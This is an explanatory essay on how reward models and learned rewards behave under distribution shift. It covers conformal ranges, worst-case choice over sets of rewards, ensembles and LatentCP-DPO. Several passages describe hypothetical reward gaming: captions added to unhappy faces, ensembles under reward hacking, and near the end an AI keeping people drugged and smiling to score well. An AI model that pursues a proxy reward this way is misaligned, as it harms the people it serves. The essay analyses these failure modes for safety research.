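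Conformal ranges for the same reward model depend heavily on the weights. Unweighted 90% ranges would have zero width because 99% of the calibration errors are zero, and they would cover only 53% of the selected responses. With the correct weights and enough calibration cases, the ranges would include every possible reward. These ranges would be valid, and developers could see from their width that they shouldn't rely on the score.

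Conformal calibration requires only observed ratings, whereas the bound requires the error relative to the true reward, which Tang and colleagues say developers typically cannot observe when people only compare responses. But the bound makes it easy to separate two sources of shift, because C is at most the product of a factor for the change in prompts and a factor for the change in policy. Developers can compute likelihood ratios for the policy, but they usually have to estimate how the prompts have changed because users choose them.

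### What the policy's probabilities leave out

*Conformal Policy Control* states that the change in policy is the only difference between past and future "if we assume the environment is stationary". An agent's developers know how often it will take each action, but that doesn't tell them how people or the world will respond.

In the medical example, suppose new research shows that a tenth of the detailed answers are harmful. The capped policy gives detailed answers 80.5% of the time, so its failure rate rises from 3.4% to 11.4%, above the 5% limit. The safy policy's rate would rise only to 4.9%. Every likelihood ratio was correct, but the method allowed the chatbot to give twice as many detailed answers because they were harmless in the old calibration data.

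Tang and colleagues make the same assumption in another form. In their "reward shift", developers use the reward model on different responses, but the true reward of each response stays fixed. If the true reward also changes, the bound must include its average change over the new responses. An average drop of 0.2 would raise the bound in the best-of-64 example from 0.57 to 0.77.

The assumption that the distribution of labels given an input stays fixed is safer for proteins than for human judgements. A protein's brightness doesn't depend on how many similar ones the engineer has made. But a person who has read a hundred answers full of bold type may come to dislike it, in which case the agent has caused concept shift by writing those answers.

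Recalibrating on fresh labels avoids the need to assume that old ones still apply. *C-GRPO* (Fayyazi, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal thresholds during training to decide how many responses a language model should generate for each problem. It recalibrates at regular intervals on new responses from the current policy, so it needs no likelihood ratios. It generated 49% to 70% fewer responses than training with a fixed number, at about the same accuracy. Recalibration takes little effort because the tasks are mathematics, science and code, where a program can check each answer. With a reward learned from human judgements, people would have to rate the new responses at each recalibration.

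## What does worst-case choice over a set of rewards protect against after a shift?

Rating new responses throughout training takes a lot of human work. Developers can instead make an agent cautious about the judgements it already has. The agent keeps a set of rewards that fit those judgements, finds the lowest reward that any member of the set gives each action, and picks the action whose lowest reward is highest. This protects against uncertainty about which member of the set is right, but it does not help if the true reward is outside the set, as it may be after a shift.

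### Why the worst case is a floor

Suppose two candidate rewards fit the human judgements equally well, and the agent has three possible actions.

| Action | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Slightly new | 8 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Very new | 20 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A worst-case agent picks the slightly new action, which is worth at least 6 whichever reward is true, while an agent that maximises the average picks the very new action, which may be worth nothing.

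Researchers who study learning from fixed datasets call this rule pessimism. *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓₚ Confidence Sets* (2022) gives a short proof that it also limits how much the agent loses by being cautious. Let b be the action that is truly best and c the one the agent chooses. Write true(·) for an action's true value and low(·) for its worst case. Then

true(b) − true(c) = [true(b) − low(b)] + [low(b) − low(c)] + [low(c) − true(c)]

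The second bracket is at most zero because the agent chose the action with the highest worst case. The third is at most zero if the true reward is in the set. The loss is then at most true(b) − low(b), which depends only on the uncertainty about the best action's reward. If reward 1 is true, this limit is 20 and the actual loss is 12. If reward 2 is true, both are zero.

Suppose the true reward is a third one, under which the slightly new action is worth −10. The agent still chooses that action, because its calculation uses only the two rewards in its set. The supposed minimum of 6 is therefore 16 points too high.

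### What a miss can cost

If a prediction set has 90% coverage, the worst-case reward over the set is a lower bound on the actual reward 90% of the time. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that worst-case choice over a prediction set is the best rule for an agent that wants the highest reward it can count on with probability 1 − α. Their proof considers every data distribution under which the set has its stated coverage, so it does not apply after a shift that lowers coverage below that level.

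Their criterion also ignores how bad the remaining cases are. Wang and Dobriban (2026), in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets*, therefore study the expected loss. If a set misses the truth with probability at most α at a given input, the largest possible expected loss from an action is

(worst loss inside the set) + α · (worst loss outside − worst loss inside)

when the loss outside is the larger of the two.

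Suppose a medical chatbot can give a bold answer or a cautious one. The bold answer has a loss of at most 2 if the truth is in the prediction set and up to 100 otherwise, while the cautious one always has a loss of 15. With a miss rate of 10%, the bold answer's largest expected loss is 2 + 0.1 · 98 = 11.8, so it looks better. If a shift reduces coverage to 55%, as in the earlier example with weighted sets, its largest expected loss rises to 46.1. The bold answer is preferable by this measure only while the miss rate stays below about 13%.

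Wang and Dobriban's rule accounts for misses, but it requires the right miss rate. Their derivation assumes coverage at every input, while their practical algorithm guarantees coverage only on average and under exchangeability.

### Ranges of values and sets of functions

A set of rewards can mean a range of possible values for one response, which is what conformal prediction normally provides. It can also mean a set of reward functions, each of which assigns a value to every response.

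The coverage of conformal ranges is an average over inputs. Pan and colleagues prove that the coverage of their reward ranges approaches the chosen level at almost every input as the data grow. They assume that new responses come from the same distribution as the calibration data and that the model's estimates converge to the true distribution of rewards. If either assumption fails, an agent that seeks high rewards can end up choosing responses whose ranges are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the same problem for reward models that are accurate on average.

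A confidence set of whole functions avoids this problem if one fixed reward function produced all the judgements and is among the candidates. For a finite list of K candidates, such a set takes three steps to construct:

1. For each candidate, calculate the probability of the observed judgements if that candidate were true. This is its likelihood.
2. Find the candidate with the highest likelihood.
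3. For 95% confidence, keep every candidate whose likelihood is at least 0.05/K of the highest.

With 1,000 candidates, the cut-off is one part in 20,000. The ratio of any wrong candidate's likelihood to the true reward's averages at most 1 over the judgements people could have given. By Markov's inequality, that ratio exceeds 20,000 with probability at most 1/20,000. The chance that any of the 1,000 candidates has a likelihood more than 20,000 times the true reward's is therefore at most 5%, so the true reward survives with probability at least 95%.

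The set can still exclude bad candidates quickly. Suppose the best candidate gives each choice people actually make a probability of 90%, and a rival gives it 10%. Each choice favours the best candidate by a factor of nine, so five choices are enough to remove the rival.

*Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a version for infinite classes of reward functions, where a measure of the class's size replaces K. Its algorithm then chooses the policy with the best worst case over the set.

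The argument makes no assumption about how the inputs arose. If the true function is in the set, its value is in the resulting range at every input, including inputs that an agent picks because they look good. The 5% risk comes from the judgements in the training data, and new inputs do not increase it.

| What happens | Conformal ranges of values | Confidence set of functions |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs change | Coverage can fall unless weights correct for the change | Coverage stays the same |
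| The assumed class of rewards is wrong | Coverage stays the same | Coverage can fail |
| Evaluators change their standards | Coverage can fail | Coverage can fail |

### What a correct class of functions buys

Assuming that the true relation belongs to a given class of functions can replace the need for overlap. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that picks the function in the class with the highest likelihood on the source data, without weights. If the assumption is true and some technical conditions hold, no method can do better under covariate shift by more than a constant factor. The result does not require any limit on the likelihood ratio.

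The courier's 200-kilometre trip shows the difference. The conformal range was infinite because no old trip was longer than 30 kilometres. Suppose, however, that average delivery time is proportional to distance, and that individual times vary around this average with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. With 1,000 old trips whose root-mean-square length is 15 kilometres, the standard error of the predicted average for 200 kilometres is

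10 · 200 / (15 · √1,000) ≈ 4.2 minutes

This precision depends on assuming that travel time is proportional to distance. If a kilometre takes two minutes in town but only one on the motorway that begins after 30 kilometres, the firm predicts 400 minutes for a 200-kilometre trip that takes 230. Data from more short trips would make the prediction more precise without correcting it. Ge and colleagues also show that when the assumed model class is wrong, unweighted fitting is no longer the best choice, and weighted fitting is optimal in some worst cases if the likelihood ratio is bounded.

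### Features that never varied separately

Even with the right class, the old judgements may not determine the reward in new situations. Suppose the reward is

r(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. In training, the two features were always equal, as smiles and "happy" captions were in Armstrong's pictures. Whenever both features equal v, the reward is v for every choice of weights, so all the weights fit perfectly.

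On a new input with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, the reward is w₁, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The rewards in the set now disagree, which is the ambiguity that Armstrong calls reward splintering. A worst-case agent maximises whichever feature is smaller, because the lowest reward puts all the weight on that feature. It gains nothing by adding captions to unhappy faces, so it looks for actions that raise both features.

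Suppose the true reward also depends on a third feature:

r(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ − 5x₃

If x₃ indicates an injury and nobody in the training data was injured, the third term was always zero, so the old set still fits every judgement. For an action that makes all three features equal to 1, the true reward is −4, but every reward in the set gives 1, so the agent has no reason for caution.

Adding x₃ to the assumed class would make the set include the true reward again. But the data contain no information about x₃'s weight, so the range of values the action could have depends only on the limits the developers choose. If they allow weights from −10 to 10, the action could be worth anything from −9 to 11, and if they set no limits, its worst case is minus infinity. An agent that allows for every feature that never varied in the data will avoid changing any of them, even when the change would be good.

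A conformal method can do better here if x₃ is part of the recorded input. There is no overlap at x₃ = 1, so the method can return every possible reward instead of a confident wrong answer. If nobody recorded injuries, neither method can detect the problem.

### Several reward models with the same mistake

Listing all the neural networks that fit a set of judgements is impractical, so developers often train an ensemble of several reward models instead and use their average or lowest score. The ensemble is not guaranteed to contain the true reward.

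*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging reward models helps when their errors cancel out. The performance gap then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of models. But if the models share a bias, the trained chatbot approaches the chatbot that is best for the biased average, however many models there are.

Taking the lowest score may not remove the bias either. Suppose five models each overrate a response by 2 points on average, and their errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest of the five scores is still about 0.84 points too high on average.

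Models trained on the same judgements are likely to share mistakes about anything those judgements leave out. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) notes that different random starting points, or even different models, do not guarantee different errors. It cites a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, partly because all the members came from the same language model. The paper concludes that estimating a shared error requires information from outside the ensemble.

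### From comparisons to cautious training

Liu and colleagues' LatentCP-DPO, which builds conformal sets for comparisons, also uses a worst case during training. It modifies Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on human comparisons without a separate reward model. The chatbot's probabilities imply a reward, which is higher for responses that are more probable under the chatbot than under a reference model.

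The method uses two miss rates, γ for comparisons and a larger one, α, for rewards. With γ = 0.1 and α = 0.3, it works as follows for pairs of responses:

1. Train a first version of the chatbot on part of the labelled comparisons.
2. Use the other part to calibrate 90% prediction sets for which response people prefer. For responses A and B, the set may contain A, B, both or neither.
3. Keep every reward difference under which the human choice would fall in the set with probability at least 1 − γ/α, or two thirds. If the set contains only A, the method keeps differences that give A at least a two-thirds chance of winning. If it contains both or neither, the method keeps every difference.
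4. Train the final chatbot on new pairs without labels. For each pair, consider the reward difference in the set that makes the chatbot's implied preferences fit worst, and train the chatbot to improve that worst fit.

When the set contains only A, the training objective for that pair is optimized when the chatbot's implied preference for A is two-thirds. Ordinary DPO would push that preference towards 100% after a single label for A. When the set contains both responses, the optimal preference is 50%. The method therefore weakens preferences that the data do not clearly support.

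If the true reward difference is in the set, the worst case is a lower bound on how well the chatbot's implied preferences fit human choices, but not on how good its responses are. Liu and colleagues connect the two in a separate theorem, whose bound grows when the compared responses are poor evidence about the responses the trained chatbot gives.

### The coverage theorem

The third step comes from *Beyond Prediction* (Zheng, Zhou and Zhu, 2026), which constructs sets for quantities that nobody observes directly. For each pair, let m be the probability, under the true reward difference, that the human choice falls outside the prediction set. Since the prediction sets have 90% coverage, m averages at most 0.1. The method excludes the true difference only if m exceeds γ/α, or one third. By Markov's inequality, this happens with probability at most 0.1/(1/3) = 0.3, which is α.

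If the formula linking rewards to choices is off by Δ on average, m can average γ + Δ. Dividing this by γ/α gives the bound mentioned earlier, α(1 + Δ/γ).

If a shift causes the prediction sets to miss 25% of new comparisons instead of 10%, the limit for the rewards rises from 30% to 0.25/(1/3) = 75%. At a miss rate of one third, the limit reaches 100%, so there is no guarantee.

Zheng and colleagues stress that their result is a prediction set for the unknown quantity in one new case, not a confidence set for a fixed quantity shared by all cases. LatentCP-DPO likewise builds a separate set of reward differences for each pair. Its coverage is an average over pairs, so it lacks the protection against changed inputs that a confidence set of whole reward functions can offer.

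### A bias that more prompts do not remove

Worst-case choice can make the chatbot understate a preference even without a shift. Suppose people prefer A to B 95% of the time for the only prompt in the data. With a large calibration batch, the 90% prediction set contains only A, and the method trains the chatbot to imply that people prefer A two thirds of the time. Adding more unlabelled copies of the prompt does not bring that figure closer to 95%.

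Liu and colleagues prove that such cases exist for any number of unlabelled examples. Their more general lower bound has one term that shrinks as unlabelled examples accumulate and another that remains while the miss rates and the calibration data stay fixed. In a simulation with known rewards, the chatbot's shortfall fell from 0.000566 with 128 unlabelled examples to 0.0000273 with about a million, approaching a limit of 0.0000266. The permanent bias in that case was therefore very small but not zero.

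Removing the conformal restriction made rankings much less accurate. In a test that combined real prompts with artificial rewards, Liu and colleagues compared their method, LatentCP-DPO, with one that guarded against every possible distribution of human rankings. LatentCP-DPO's policy ranked 81% of pairs correctly. The other method's policy ranked only 50% correctly, no better than guessing, even though the set of all distributions always contains the true one.

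### What the experiments tested

The main experiment used Nectar, a public collection of ranked chatbot responses. Each prompt had six responses, which can be ranked in 720 ways. The researchers set γ to 0.2 and α to 0.3, so the guarantee for the rewards was only 70%.

After training, Liu and colleagues used each chatbot's implied rewards to build new prediction sets for rankings. Averaged over 50 coverage levels, the sets from LatentCP-DPO were 2.78% smaller than those from ordinary DPO. Accuracy on pairs was almost the same, at 66.6% against 66.5%. At 90% coverage, the average set still contained about 437 of the 720 possible rankings.

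Such large sets provide little direction for training. With γ at 0.28, only 28% of prompts had at least one pair of responses that every ranking in the set put in the same order. With γ at 0.01, only 0.15% did.

LatentCP-DPO helped most clearly when the training labels were noisy. Liu and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels in HelpSteer2, a collection of human comparisons, but left the test labels unchanged. Between the fourth and eighth passes through the training data, ordinary DPO's accuracy fell from 57.1% to 54.1%, while LatentCP-DPO's stayed near 57.4%. This is evidence that the method protects against overfitting.

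Using artificial rewards for real prompts, they also tested what happens when the formula for human choices is slightly wrong. In one version, they swapped two neighbouring responses in 10% of rankings. Coverage of the rankings stayed at about 90%, and coverage of the known rewards stayed near 98%, far above the guaranteed 70%. But they made the same change in the training, calibration and test data, so the test data remained exchangeable with the calibration data.

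### Which assumption fails in a novel situation

Exchangeability is the first assumption to fail. The coverage theorem requires each new prompt, its candidate responses and their true relative rewards to be exchangeable with those in the calibration data. A new subject or an unfamiliar style of answer breaks this condition even if the formula for human choices is exactly right. Drift in a chatbot's responses during training can also break it.

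If only the inputs have changed, weighting could repair the method. The Markov argument requires prediction sets with a miss rate of at most γ on the new comparisons, whether they come from ordinary or weighted calibration. The sets of rewards would still have the usual limits of weighting, including its failure under concept shift.

The formula for human choices may also fail, because it assumes that choices depend only on differences in reward. In an unfamiliar subject, evaluators might choose the longer answer because they cannot judge which is correct. If the label is meant to be quality, the penalty Δ could then be large, and comparisons alone would not reveal it.

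### Armstrong's conservative mix

Armstrong proposes a different form of caution for cases where two rewards fit the same data. Suppose an AI learns from videos of happy humans. It might learn to value human happiness, R₁, or videos of happy humans, R₂. He regards it as progress if the AI even generates R₁ as a candidate. It could then ask people which reward is right, or maximise a mix such as

log(R₁) + log(R₂)

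Suppose the AI has 100 units of resources, and each unit can produce either one unit of happiness or 1,000 videos. Maximising the plain sum of the rewards would put everything into videos, because each unit of resources produces more of them. The logarithmic mix splits the resources equally, which Armstrong says produces a lot of videos but also a lot of happy humans. If happiness is what matters, the equal split wastes half of the resources, which is far better than wasting all of them by maximising the plain sum.

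The equal split does not depend on the units of measurement, because counting videos in thousands only subtracts a constant from the mix. A worst-case rule that compares raw scores does depend on them. Here it would put 99.9 units into happiness, but measuring happiness on a different scale could reverse the result.

The mix is also less cautious than the worst-case rule because a large gain in one reward can make up for a large loss in the other. Maximising the sum of the logarithms is the same as maximising the product, so the AI would choose one unit of happiness and a million videos over 100 units of happiness and 100 videos. A worst-case rule with the same scores would choose the second option.

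Neither rule helps if both candidates omit something important. Suppose people also need control over their own lives, which everyone in the training videos had. The AI can let people live normally, which scores 50 under both R₁ and R₂, or keep them permanently drugged and smiling, which scores 90 under both. The true values are 50 and 0. The AI would choose the drugs under the plain sum, the logarithmic mix, the worst case, or any other rule that ranks an option higher when it scores higher on both candidates.

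Asking people to choose between R₁ and R₂ would not reveal the mistake unless they could answer "neither". They would also need to see a case where the missing feature matters, such as that of the drugged people. Their answer would then be a label from the new situation, which no combination of the old candidates can supply.
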